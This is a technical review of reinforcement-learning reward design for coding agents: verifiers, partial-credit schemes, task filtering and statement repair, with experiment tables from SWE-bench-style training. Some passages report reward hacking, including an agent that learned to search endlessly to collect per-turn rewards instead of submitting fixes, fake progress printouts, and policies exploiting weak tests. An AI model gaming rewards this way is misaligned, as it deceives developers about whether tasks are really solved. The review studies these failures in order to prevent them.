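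TinyV works on individual answers. A rule-based checker grades each mathematical answer first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model then rechecks only the rejected ones. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points with 6% more time per training step, but note that TinyV's own false-positive rate is unknown.

That rate matters because a second verifier can turn a correct rejection into a false positive. On one mathematics benchmark, a different language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Suppose a model with these error rates reviewed every patch that the tests rejected. $J$ would rise from 0.5 to 0.58 on a task whose tests reject half of the correct patches and all of the wrong ones, but it would fall from 1 to 0.66 on a task with perfect tests.

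### Why hidden demands escape these corrections

Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the solution is correct. A test that requires an exact error message breaks this assumption, because whether it rejects a correct patch depends entirely on whether the patch produces that message. The average error rate doesn't help distinguish rejected correct patches from wrong ones.

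Suppose such a test rejects 80% of correct patches and all wrong ones, and the developer knows these rates exactly. With the forward weights above, a pass gets +0.8 and a failure gets −0.2. The average over all correct patches is 0, as intended. But correct patches with the expected message get +0.8 and other correct patches get −0.2, the same as wrong patches, so the update still teaches the agent to produce the expected message.

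In practice, the developer would have a single estimate for many tasks, which makes the correction less accurate. If half the tasks have this test and the other half have perfect tests, the average false-negative rate is 40%, assuming both halves produce equally many correct patches. The weights are then +0.4 for a patch that passes and −0.6 for one that fails. On the faulty tasks, a correct patch has an average weight of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.4, so the update makes correct patches less likely. On the sound tasks, the correction needlessly reduces the penalty for wrong patches.

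Results from mathematics support this. When Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers with the model's own typical mistakes, forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to exploit.

A second verifier could in principle recognise that a patch rejected for its wording is correct. But its task would be harder than that of a mathematical verifier, which usually only has to decide whether two answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, are equivalent. It would have to interpret the issue, find the failed assertion, and judge whether the agent had enough information to satisfy it. That last judgement concerns the test rather than the patch, so repeating it for every rollout of the same task would be wasteful.

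## Partial credit for passing some of the tests

If one of the required tests can never pass, all-or-nothing grading gives a correct patch no reward, however many times the grader is rerun. Partial credit reduces this error by giving the patch some reward for each test it passes.

Developers usually adopt partial credit to get more gradients from hard tasks, not to cope with faulty tests. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that if each rollout has a 5% chance of solving a task, 66% of groups of eight rollouts produce no gradient under all-or-nothing grading.

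### The pass fraction and its variants

Suppose $m$ tests count towards the grade, and $o_t(p)$ is 1 if patch $p$ passes test $t$ and 0 if it fails. The pass fraction is

$$R(p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} o_t(p)$$

This formula gives every test the same weight, although most tasks have many more pass-to-pass than fail-to-pass tests. Let $f$ be the share of fail-to-pass tests that a patch passes, and $g$ the share of pass-to-pass tests. Several variants treat the two differently or change the weights:

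- **Harmonic mean.** Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, test the reward $2fg/(f+g)$, which is 0 for a patch that passes no fail-to-pass test.
- **Credit only if nothing breaks.** Mehta and colleagues give a reward of $f$ if every pass-to-pass test passes, and 0 otherwise. A patch that passes 3 of 12 fail-to-pass tests gets 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and breaks an existing test gets 0.
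- **Weights that follow the policy.** The CodeLift method merges tests that pass and fail on the same patches, so a hundred tests that always agree count as one. It then gives more weight to tests that fewer kinds of patch pass, and no weight to tests that every patch passes.
- **Extra reward for finishing.** For command-line tasks, *SETA* (2026) adds 0.2 to the pass fraction if every test passes. In programming contests, *RefineRL* (2026) counts the tests passed before the first failure and squares their share of the total, which makes the later tests worth more.

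Partial credit does produce more gradients. In *SETA*, it raised the share of tasks with useful variation in reward from 49% to 86%.

### Two broken tests out of ten

Suppose a task has ten fail-to-pass tests, and a package update after validation makes two of them impossible to pass. All-or-nothing grading then gives every patch a reward of 0, including the reference fix, so the task contributes no gradient.

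The pass fraction still ranks the patches. If four patches pass 8, 6, 4 and 4 of the ten tests, their rewards are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.166, which gives advantages of +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Without the two broken tests, the rewards would be 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, and the advantages would be the same. The broken tests multiply every reward by 0.8, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor.

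The update does lose any information that only the two broken tests provided. If they were the only tests of time-zone handling, a patch that ignores time zones gets the same reward as one that handles them correctly.

Some variants don't provide this protection. If the broken tests are pass-to-pass tests, the rule of Mehta and colleagues gives every patch 0, as all-or-nothing grading does. Under the reward in *RefineRL*, if the third of ten tests is broken, no patch can score above (2/10)², or 0.04, because the tests after it don't count.

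The example also depends on the task having several fail-to-pass tests. Tao and colleagues report a median of one per task in SWE-bench Verified and three in SWE-bench Pro. If a task's only fail-to-pass test is broken, the pass fraction measures only whether the patch preserves existing behaviour.

### Two new tests among a hundred

Suppose a task has 2 fail-to-pass and 98 pass-to-pass tests. An empty patch scores 0.98 and a correct one scores 1.00. A single flaky test changes the score by 0.01, half the difference between them. The table compares the rewards for five patches.

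| Patch | All or nothing | Pass fraction | Harmonic mean | Credit only if nothing breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes one new test, breaks nothing | 0 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, but one old test fails by chance | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Passes both new tests, breaks five old ones | 0 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0 |

When the reward is the fraction of tests passed, an empty patch scores higher than a patch that passes both new tests but breaks five old ones. If four rollouts in a group submit the empty patch and four submit the other, their advantages are +1 and −1, so the update trains the agent to submit nothing. All-or-nothing grading would give this group no gradient, because all eight rollouts would fail.

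Dividing by the standard deviation makes the noise worse. Suppose all eight rollouts submit empty patches and a flaky test fails on one of them. Seven rewards are 0.98 and one is 0.97, with a standard deviation of about 0.0033. Dividing by it multiplies the differences by about 300, so the patch that failed the flaky test gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. The advantages would be the same if seven patches had solved the task and one had failed.

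Without the division, the advantages would be only about −0.009 and +0.001. But real progress would also have little effect. One correct patch alongside seven empty ones would get an advantage of +0.0175, compared with +0.875 under all-or-nothing grading.

The other two variants remove the advantage of an empty patch, but each has a weakness. The variant that allows no broken tests gives a correct patch 0 after one chance failure, while a half-finished patch gets 0.5. The harmonic mean barely changes after one chance failure or even after five real regressions, so it hardly penalizes a patch that breaks working code.

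### Experiments on coding agents

Xu and colleagues compared these rewards on repository tasks. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,455 tasks from R2E-Gym, with eight rollouts per group, and varied only the reward and how it was assigned to the steps of a rollout. The table shows the share of benchmark tasks each resulting model solved in one attempt.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, Python tasks |
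|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| All or nothing | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| Harmonic mean | 34.5% | 16.9% |
| Harmonic mean, intermediate patches also graded | 35.6% | 19.4% |
| CodeLift weights, final patch only | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| CodeLift weights, intermediate patches also graded | 38.3% | 20.2% |

The plain pass fraction is missing because training with it collapsed early, and the team evaluated it only up to step 50. The average penalty for breaking existing tests was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. Patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of the positive advantages. This matches the example with a hundred tests. The default setup did not divide by the standard deviation, so that division can't explain the collapse.

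Getting a gradient from more groups was not enough to improve results. The harmonic mean avoided the collapse but did no better than all-or-nothing grading on SWE-bench Verified. CodeLift did better, and 75.1% of its groups produced a gradient, compared with 47.9% under all-or-nothing grading. However, each result comes from a single training seed, and CodeLift's lead on SWE-bench Verified was just 1.2 points when it graded only the final patch. In a second setup, with a different Qwen model and tasks from SWE-rebench, the full CodeLift method led all-or-nothing grading by 1.0 to 1.7 points on SWE-bench Pro.

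Much of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came from grading the code after each of the agent's own test runs, which added an average of 2.35 gradings per rollout. On an unstable task, each extra grading is another chance for a flaky test to affect the update.

Mehta and colleagues used their stricter rule to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points on all six benchmarks they tried. They did not train a second model with all-or-nothing rewards, so the gains can't be attributed to partial credit.

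Their analysis does show why partial credit is attractive. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for new features, the untrained model's median failed attempt passed 86% of the target tests. But the share of tests passed can be a poor measure of how much work remains. In one task with 20 requirements, the model missed only one, by defining two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed as a result.

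*Explore More, Drift Less* argues that larger groups of rollouts make partial credit unnecessary. For a task that the policy solves 5% of the time, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure rises from 34% with eight rollouts to 81% with 32. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on simulated-app tasks with groups of 32. It solved 79.5% of test tasks after training with all-or-nothing rewards and 77.7% after training with the fraction of tests passed as the reward. Each result comes from a single run, and the paper calls the difference "suggestive rather than established".

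Reducing the group size to eight lowered the score by 16.4 points, although that run also used only a quarter as many rollouts. The paper used all-or-nothing rewards in all its software repair training, with −0.2 for attempts that produced no usable patch, so it did not test partial credit there.

Larger groups help with hard tasks, but not if a required test can never pass.

On programming contest problems, partial credit seems to change the speed of learning more than the final result. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways, rewarding either the fraction of tests passed or only passing all of them. Rewarding the fraction gave faster progress at first, but the lead shrank. By the end, the model trained this way did slightly better with one attempt per problem and worse with many. The two rewards led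 to different outcomes on only 97 training tasks.

### Credit for steps along the way

Milestone rewards give credit for reaching a stage of the work. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on data-science competitions from Kaggle, where many early programs crashed before producing an answer. A program that failed got −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it had finished, such as loading the data or training a model. A working program got its competition score, usually between −1 and 1, so a crashed program could not outrank it.

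A separate, fixed copy of the model added the print statements that recorded each stage, because the agent could otherwise have learned to print "loaded data" without loading any. Yang and colleagues tested the milestones on three tasks. Average scores rose and levelled off sooner with milestones, and more runs without them never produced a valid solution.

Partial credit based on tests is only as reliable as the tests. Tao and colleagues train their repair agent with one chosen test per task. A usable patch gets a reward of 0.1 if it fails that test and 0.2 if it passes that test but not the full set. If it passes everything, it gets 1.0 after revisions or 1.5 at the first attempt. In one experiment, they replaced the developers' test with one written by a model. A correct patch that the generated test rejected got 0.1, the same as a wrong one. The system trained with generated tests solved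 70.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.6% when training used the developers' tests.

Rewards for individual actions can also outweigh the reward for the result. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter model a reward of up to 0.4 per turn for correct formatting and successful tool calls. The outcome reward was −2 for no submission, −1 for an empty patch, 0 for a patch that failed the tests and 10 for one that passed.

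If these rewards add up, an agent that searches files for all 15 turns and never submits can collect −2 + 15 × 0.4 = 4. One that submits a failing patch on the fifth turn gets at most 5 × 0.4 = 2. The model learned to repeat searches until it ran out of turns, and the share of attempts that ended with a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4%.

Sun and colleagues fixed this by gating the rewards, so the points for individual turns count only if the agent submits a nonempty patch. In the example, the searching agent then gets −2 and the other still gets 2. The submission rate rose to 93.8% after 75 training steps, then fell to 80.6% after 100. The experiment shows that gating prevents one kind of collapse, but it doesn't show that gating teaches an agent to fix bugs, because the model still solved only 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

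Intermediate rewards can also require a lot of computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) studied rewards computed by sampling extra continuations, though not on repository tasks. In one setup, training with these rewards was ahead by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but behind when the comparison accounted for generated tokens or computing time.

### Scores from a learned reward model

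A learned reward model can give a continuous score without running any tests. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read a complete rollout and answer whether it had solved the issue. The probability of "yes" is a score $s$ between 0 and 1, which they add to the test result:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent did not finish} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

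If a faulty test rejects every patch in a group, the scores can still separate better patches from worse ones. An agent trained with a reward that combined the scores with test results solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained with test results alone. An agent trained with the scores alone learned quickly at first but ended up behind the one trained with the combined reward.

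The learned score also has errors. Among Qwen3-Coder-Max rollouts, a solved rollout scores higher than an unsolved one about 77% of the time. The comparison covers rollouts from all 500 tasks, so some of this accuracy may come from recognising easy tasks, which doesn't help to rank attempts at the same task. *BoostAPR* (2026) found that its reward model for program repair worked better when it saw only the patch, and suggests that the surrounding context may have led the model to give higher scores to patches for easier issues.

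A reward model can be good at picking the best patch and still harm training. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of a reward model that were almost equally good at choosing among finished patches. One was worse at separating solved from unsolved rollouts, and its scores were poor estimates of the probability of success. Training with that version became unstable and collapsed.

The reward model also learned from the results of fail-to-pass tests in collections such as SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench. If those tests reject correct work, the model learns from wrong labels. It may not reproduce every error, because a sentence required by one project helps little in judging work on another. But nobody has measured its accuracy on tasks known to be faulty.

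### Which faults partial credit can soften

Partial credit helps most with build faults that break some of the tests. It does nothing if a missing package prevents the whole test suite from loading.

With partial credit, a flaky test removes only a small part of a correct patch's reward, but dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can restore the full penalty. If the container crashes before the tests start, there is no fraction of passed tests to calculate, so the rollout must still be masked or rerun.

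Partial credit gives mixed results when tests make hidden demands. Suppose one of ten tests requires an exact error message. Two correct patches use that message and pass all ten tests, four correct patches word it differently and pass nine, and two wrong patches both pass the same five tests. The table shows the patches' advantages divided by the standard deviation.

| Reward | Correct, expected message | Correct, other wording | Wrong |
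|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Pass fraction | +0.91 | +0.39 | −1.69 |
| CodeLift weights, final patch only | +1.61 | −0.23 | −1.15 |

Rewarding the fraction of tests passed gives the correct patches that use other wording a positive advantage. CodeLift's weights make that advantage negative again. Few kinds of patch pass the unfair test, so CodeLift treats it as a hard test and gives it two thirds of the total weight. *SETA* requires every test to assess a goal stated in the task, a check that would exclude such tests.

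As the policy improves, the pass fraction stops protecting correct patches from the unfair test. If all eight patches are correct but only two contain the expected message, those two get a reward of 1.0 and the other six get 0.9. The advantages are then +1.73 and −0.58, the same as under all-or-nothing grading. If the unfair test is the only fail-to-pass test, a correct patch with different wording scores no higher than an empty one.

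Partial credit can't correct false positives either, and it also gives some reward to patches that leave the bug in place.

Partial credit is therefore most useful while nobody knows which tests are broken. Once a developer finds them, removing them from the grade ranks patches the same way partial credit does in the ten-test example, and a fully correct patch can again earn a reward of 1.

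## Filtering tasks before training

Developers can exclude a task from training even after it passes its execution checks. They commonly decide based on how often sampled rollouts earn the reward, or on whether a judge thinks the task statement and the tests match.

### Filters based on rewards

A pass-rate filter needs only the rewards of a few rollouts per task. Zhang and colleagues cite the training recipe of Kimi-Dev, a coding model, which drops tasks that the model never solves, and DAPO, which drops groups of rollouts whose rewards are all equal. Such a group contributes no gradient, so dropping it mainly makes room in the batch for one that does.

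*ProgAgent* (2026) applies a stricter filter to tasks in which an agent must combine several software tools. It keeps a task only if the model's pass rate is above 0 and below 80% at every data size tested. This filter removed 35 of 250 tasks. Before the filtering, another agent had written its own solution to each task, and the developers had repaired the faults it found. A pass rate of 0 was therefore better evidence that a task was difficult than it would be in an unaudited collection.

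Developers can also filter during training. Liu and colleagues drop a task as soon as all eight rollouts in a group pass, or after three consecutive groups in which all eight fail. In one run, this reduced the share of rollouts in groups where every rollout received the same reward from 49.4% in the first 100 updates to 19.6% in updates 401 to 500. Waiting for three groups keeps more hard tasks in training. A policy that solves a task 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight rollouts in a group, but only a 29% chance of doing so three times in a row.

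Retiring the failed tasks saved rollouts but did not improve the model. The average score on SWE-bench Verified was 53.2% with the full rule and 53.9% when only solved tasks were retired, a difference within the noise.

None of these rules uses the task statement, the tests or the patches, so they can't tell a hard task from a faulty one.

### Filters based on judged quality

A quality filter uses a judge's verdict on the task itself, such as whether the issue is clear and the tests match it. Filtering for clear issues reduced the collection of Badertdinov and colleagues from 41,349 tasks to 32,079. Unlike a pass rate, which changes as the model improves, a verdict that a test demands an error message not given in the issue stays valid for any model.

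Reflection uses both kinds of filter. The company started with several million tasks from all domains, including mathematics and web search, and kept nearly one million. It first removed tasks with noisy rewards, then those that were too easy or too hard for the model. During training, additional judges examined groups with no successes to determine whether the task was hard, unclear, broken or wrongly graded.

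### Audited tasks against original tasks

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a controlled test of whether auditing tasks improves the trained model. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks from SWE-Gym:

- The **original set** has unchanged statements and tests. The untrained model had never solved 77 of the tasks in eight attempts and had sometimes solved the other 435.
- The **filtered set** keeps those 435 tasks and replaces the 77 never-solved ones with other sometimes-solved tasks.
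- The **audited set** contains only tasks that passed the audit, 42 of them with a repaired statement.
- The **audited set with added tests** has the same tasks as the audited set, plus new tests that catch some wrong patches.

The original and audited sets were matched in size and difficulty. Both have 77 never-solved tasks, and the untrained model's average pass rate was 48.3% on the original set and 49.8% on the audited one. The two sets share 314 tasks. The researchers fixed the rules for building the audited set before training on it or seeing any held-out result.

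The original set was already cleaner than a random sample of SWE-Gym. The researchers had removed unusable tasks, duplicates, pull requests that human annotators had labelled defective, and statements that a model had rated unclear. They had also limited the share of tasks that were never solved. The experiment therefore measures what the audit adds to ordinary screening.

The team trained on each set three times, using the same three random seeds. Each run had 80 updates, with 16 groups of eight rollouts per update. For each run, they picked the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that did best on 100 development tasks, then tested it on 397 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from the revised SWE-bench Pro. Neither benchmark shares a repository with the training tasks. The table shows the share of attempts that solved the task, with the standard deviation across the three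 runs.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original | 60.2 ± 2.1% | 53.5 ± 2.1% | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Filtered | 61.3 ± 2.1% | 51.4 ± 3.0% | 0.9 ± 2.5 |
| Audited | 62.6 ± 1.1% | 56.2 ± 1.3% | 3.9 ± 1.2 |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6 ± 1.0% | 57.3 ± 3.7% | 4.5 ± 2.2 |

Training on the audited set gave scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than training on the original set. Training on the filtered set gave scores 1.1 points higher on Verified and 2.1 points lower on Pro than training on the original set. The added tests made no detectable difference.

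With three runs per set, the evidence that the audit helped is good but not overwhelming. On each benchmark, the best run on the original set beat the worst run on the audited set, and the gap between the two means is a little under twice its standard error. The difference is clearer when the two benchmarks are averaged. The audited runs then gained 5.1, 2.8 and 4.0 points over the untrained model, while the original runs gained 0.4, 2.3 and 1.5. If the two sets were equally good, all three audited runs would beat all three original runs by chance one time in 20. Leaving out any single run still gives a gap of at least 1.4 points on each benchmark.

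The result for the filtered set is less certain, because it depends heavily on one run that ended 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, which is more than the original set's 1.4 but less than the audited set's 3.9. The experiment therefore shows that a pass-rate filter was no substitute for the audit, but it doesn't show that such a filter is useless.

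On the development tasks, runs on the original and audited sets scored similarly until step 40. The original runs peaked at an average of 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the audited runs ended at 53.0%. The best checkpoints came from step 20 or 30 in the original runs and step 60 or 70 in the audited runs, so selecting them avoided most of the original runs' decline. A developer who kept the last checkpoint would probably have seen a larger difference between the sets, and one who stopped at step 30 might have seen none.

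### Why dropping never-solved tasks helped so little

The pass-rate filter removes 40% of the faulty tasks in the original set and keeps the other 85. The removed tasks account for only 4% of the faulty-task groups that produce a gradient, because faulty tasks that the model never solves rarely produce one.

The replacement tasks included 12 faulty ones, so the filtered set had 97 faulty tasks in total. The share of faulty tasks fell from 28% to 19%, but their share of the gradient-carrying groups barely changed, from 20.4% to 19.9%.

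The filter achieved its usual purpose of increasing the share of groups that carry a gradient. That share was 70.8% in the filtered set, compared with 65.9% in the audited set and 61.6% in the original. Groups in which every rollout failed fell from 20.7% to 8.3% of the total. The filtered set still had the smallest average gain of the three.

The filtered set also lost the hard tasks that the model could have learned. Never-solved tasks supplied 6.9% of the gradient-carrying groups in the audited set, 2.6% in the original set and none in the filtered set. The audited set therefore had two advantages: fewer updates from unfair tests and more from hard tasks on which the model could earn a reward. Zhang and colleagues can't say how much each contributed.

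Their comparison also combines several changes, because the audit removed some tasks, repaired others and added replacements. The original and audited sets differ in 198 tasks each, and the median number of fail-to-pass tests was two in the original and one in the audited set. The study covers one model, one agent program, one training recipe and one source of tasks. The benchmarks may also contain faulty tests, which the researchers assume affect all the sets equally.

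### Two other comparisons

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model with and without its quality filter. The filtered run did better on SWE-bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with several programming languages, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The description of the experiment doesn't mention matching the training sets by size or difficulty, or repeating the runs. Low-quality tasks were much more common among tasks that a Qwen model never solved, so the filter probably made the training set easier as well as cleaner. The result agrees with the SWE-Gym experiment but adds only weak evidence about what caused the improvement.

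In a more controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,500 tasks that had passed their judge, 1,233 of them with a rewritten issue. They trained another copy of the model on 7,500 tasks that had passed only the execution check, with the same number from each of the three collections. The model trained on tasks that had passed the judge scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five steps where they compared the two.

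However, the control set consisted mostly of tasks that the judge had rejected, rather than a random sample of unfiltered tasks. The researchers added 657 accepted tasks only because R2E-Gym had too few rejected ones. Accepted tasks made up about 9% of the control set, compared with 42% of all the tasks that passed the execution check. If the benefit grows in proportion to the share of accepted tasks, the gain over a random sample would be about two thirds of the measured gain.

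About half of the rejected tasks had tests that accept a wrong patch, while fewer than a third had tests that reject a correct one. The comparison supports filtering out bad tasks in general, but it can't show how much harm comes from rejecting correct patches. The sets were also not matched in difficulty. Most comparisons in the study rest on a single run. In a related series of experiments, the researchers treat differences below about two points as noise. A lead at five checkpoints of one run is weaker evidence than a lead in five separate runs, because each checkpoint builds on the last.

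### A strong result without a quality filter

One result in the same study makes quality filtering look less important. Liu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks with their original issues and tests, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. FrogNano, a system that generates new tasks for the model during training, reached 61.5% from the same starting model with about six times as many rollouts.

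The 62.0% is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same benchmark. The average between updates 300 and 500 was 58.4%, still about 11 points above the starting model.

They attribute the result to the training recipe. In their other experiments on the same tasks, penalising long inputs and extra turns lowered the average score from 51.9% to 45.4%, and weighting each rollout equally, instead of each token, lowered it from 52.6% to 49.2%. Each change alone had a larger effect than the 2.4 and 2.7 points gained from auditing SWE-Gym, although the models and training setups differ. A developer with an unstable recipe may therefore gain more from fixing it than from cleaning the tasks.

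The model trained on the curated tasks scored 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, three points more than the model trained on R2E-Gym alone. It did no better on SWE-bench Pro. Both models scored 38.3% on the original version, and on the revised version the curated-task model scored 59.7% and the R2E-Gym model 60.5%. The training runs used different tasks and settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curation.

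The R2E-Gym run also involved some filtering, because it retired tasks by pass rate. R2E-Gym is also the cleanest of the three collections. The judge accepted 59% of its tasks that had passed the execution check, compared with 40% for Scale-SWE and 34% for SWE-rebench V2, so the same recipe might have done worse on those two.

A good recipe and good tasks may also solve different problems. The recipe keeps training stable and uses each rollout efficiently, but it can't fix the reward for a correct patch that was rejected. Testing whether a better recipe makes auditing less valuable would require training on both audited and original tasks with both a weak and a strong recipe, which neither study did.

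### What filtering costs

The most obvious drawback of filtering is that it leaves fewer tasks. Liu and colleagues kept 7,500 of 21,099, or 35.5%. The SWE-Gym audit started with 2,265 tasks and released 1,087. Of those, the untrained model always solved 379, which leaves 708 that are useful for training it. Filtering can shrink a large collection so much that the policy sees each task many times and has more opportunity to memorise it.

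Filtering removes some kinds of tasks more than others. Filtering on the issue text removed 389 of the 4,006 repositories in the collection of Badertdinov and colleagues. When Liu and colleagues curated their tasks, the share from R2E-Gym rose from 17% to 28%, while the share from SWE-rebench V2 fell from 31% to 24%. Tasks with several fail-to-pass tests are more likely to contain an unfair assertion, so auditing also tends to leave tasks whose tests check less. Reflection rebalances its pool across programming languages and repositories after filtering, which can restore the proportions but cannot recover the removed tasks.

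A judge also makes mistakes, and a strict rule for combining verdicts causes more sound tasks to be rejected. In its second review, Reflection applies three criteria to each task, asks a model about each criterion three times, and rejects the task after a single negative answer. If each of the nine answers had an independent 3% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound task, the review would discard 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24%, of the sound tasks. Answers from the same model are not fully independent, so the review would discard fewer sound tasks than this, but they would mainly be the kinds that the model tends to misread.

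Discarding disputed cases can remove tasks that require careful reading. The SWE-Gym audit removed the MONAI task on which the two model families disagreed, although the task's issue arguably supports the test. A developer can limit this loss by discarding only the tasks that both families reject and having a person review the disputed ones.

Auditing 2,265 tasks at $1.30 or more each costs at least $2,900. Each of the team's training runs on the original and audited sets took 168 to 401 GPU-hours. If a GPU-hour costs $3, a run costs about $500 to $1,200, so the audit costs as much as two to six runs. That is affordable for a set that many people will reuse. Auditing a pool of three million tasks the same way would cost about $3.9 million, which explains why developers run cheaper checks first.

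Pass-rate filters also require extra compute. Running each of 2,265 tasks eight times takes 18,120 rollouts, while a complete training run in the SWE-Gym experiment used 10,240. Retiring tasks during training needs no extra rollouts because it uses the ones the run already produces.

A developer with a limited budget could first audit the tasks that the model sometimes solves, because they supply most of the gradient. The developer can audit the never-solved tasks later, when the model starts to earn rewards on them or training needs harder tasks.

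### Why training reward cannot rank datasets

Rewards during training are not a reliable way to choose between two sets of tasks, because the tests under suspicion compute them, although comparing them would take much less compute than testing the models on a benchmark. Suppose half of a policy's patches are correct. Perfect tests would give an average reward of 0.5. Tests that reject 20% of the correct patches and accept 30% of the wrong ones would give a higher average reward, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

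The SWE-Gym experiment shows the problem in practice.

| Training set | Pass rate before training | Average reward during training | Average gain on the benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.3% | 52.1% | 1.4 |
| Filtered | 56.8% | 60.6% | 0.9 |
| Audited | 49.8% | 57.8% | 3.9 |

The filtered set had the highest reward and the smallest gain, because its tasks were easier from the start. Subtracting the initial pass rate removes this effect, and the audited set then shows the largest rise, at 8.0 points against 3.8 for each of the others. But part of that lead exists because unfair tests limit the reward that a policy can earn on the original set. The correction would also fail for tests that are too weak, since a policy that learns to exploit them raises its reward without solving more tasks. When Liu and colleagues compared weak and strengthened tests, the model trained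 with the stronger tests mastered fewer of its training tasks but did better on SWE-bench Verified.

Retiring solved tasks creates another blind spot. The remaining tasks are harder, so the average reward falls even if the policy gets no worse. Liu and colleagues correct for this by counting every retired task as solved. If $m$ of $D$ tasks have been retired and the average reward on the others is $\bar r$, the adjusted reward is

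$$\tilde r = \frac{m + (D - m)\,\bar r}{D}$$

At step 450 of the main run with the 4-billion-parameter model, 48% of the tasks had been retired and the average reward on the rest was 0.258. The adjusted reward was therefore 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.258, or 0.614. More than three quarters of it came from tasks the model was no longer attempting.

The model had started to forget the retired tasks. Its average reward on a sample of them fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500, partly because of badly formatted output. On SWE-bench Verified, its score fell by 8.6 points in the 200 steps after its peak at step 250, while the adjusted reward fell only from 0.636 to 0.614. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks with the same rule showed almost no forgetting, so retiring solved tasks is riskier for some models than for others. Testing a few retired tasks from time to time would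 reveal the problem.

Datasets therefore have to be compared on held-out tasks. Many benchmark tests also come from pull requests, though, so they may reward the same habits as faulty training tasks, such as reproducing the developers' wording. If so, benchmark scores would understate the benefit of the audit.

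## Repairing the task text and the tests

Discarding a faulty task wastes a working image and a problem the policy could have learned from. A developer can sometimes repair the task by adding a missing requirement to the statement or by changing the tests.

Adding a requirement to the issue works if the test checks something a user of the software could observe, such as an error message or the order of a list. If the test instead depends on how the developers wrote their code, the added requirement would have to describe the reference fix, which would change the task from fixing a bug to reproducing a particular implementation. Liu and colleagues therefore discarded the Azure Linux agent task, whose test requires a function to return its help text instead of printing it.

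The other option is to loosen the test, for example by accepting any error message that names the missing columns, but a looser test can also pass incorrect patches. If the task statement instead requires the exact message, a patch with any other message is incorrect, and a reward of 0 is right.

### Repairing a statement step by step

Zhang and colleagues repaired statements in SWE-Gym and left the tests unchanged in all but one task. The moto-4846 task, where removing a nonexistent permission should raise an error, shows how the procedure works:

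1. **Find the demand.** The audit had already located it. Witness patches from both model families raised the right exception but failed because their message differed from the developers'.
2. **State it.** Claude Opus 5.5 adds a short list of requirements to the end of the issue. For moto-4846, the list has one entry, which gives the message. The additions may not contain file paths, private names or the solution.
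3. **Check for leaks.** A program looks for paths and private names. Both model families check that each requirement corresponds to a disputed assertion. Two models then judge whether the text gives away the solution, and an objection from either one rejects the repair.
4. **Try the task.** The base model attempts the repaired version. If two or more attempts fail the same assertion in the same way, the two families examine one of those patches and debate whether the test is still unfair.
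5. **Audit again.** The whole audit starts over with the new statement.

That one added sentence raised the base model's successes on moto-4846 from none to seven in eight attempts.

Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 (31%) succeeded. Another 341 failed one of the checks or a trial solution, 32 failed the second audit, and in the other 31 cases the model could not write a repair. The audit had already removed 471 other tasks because no change to the statement could help. Both model families reached that judgement for 310 of them. Nearly all the others had a test that needed a private name or an internal module, or that checked the calls made to a stand-in object. Statement repair therefore fixed about one in six of the tasks with an unfair test.

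On 154 tasks that the team measured before and after repairing them, the base model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight rollouts per task afterward. The average stayed the same on 92 unchanged tasks also measured twice, so chance variation between measurements doesn't explain the rise.

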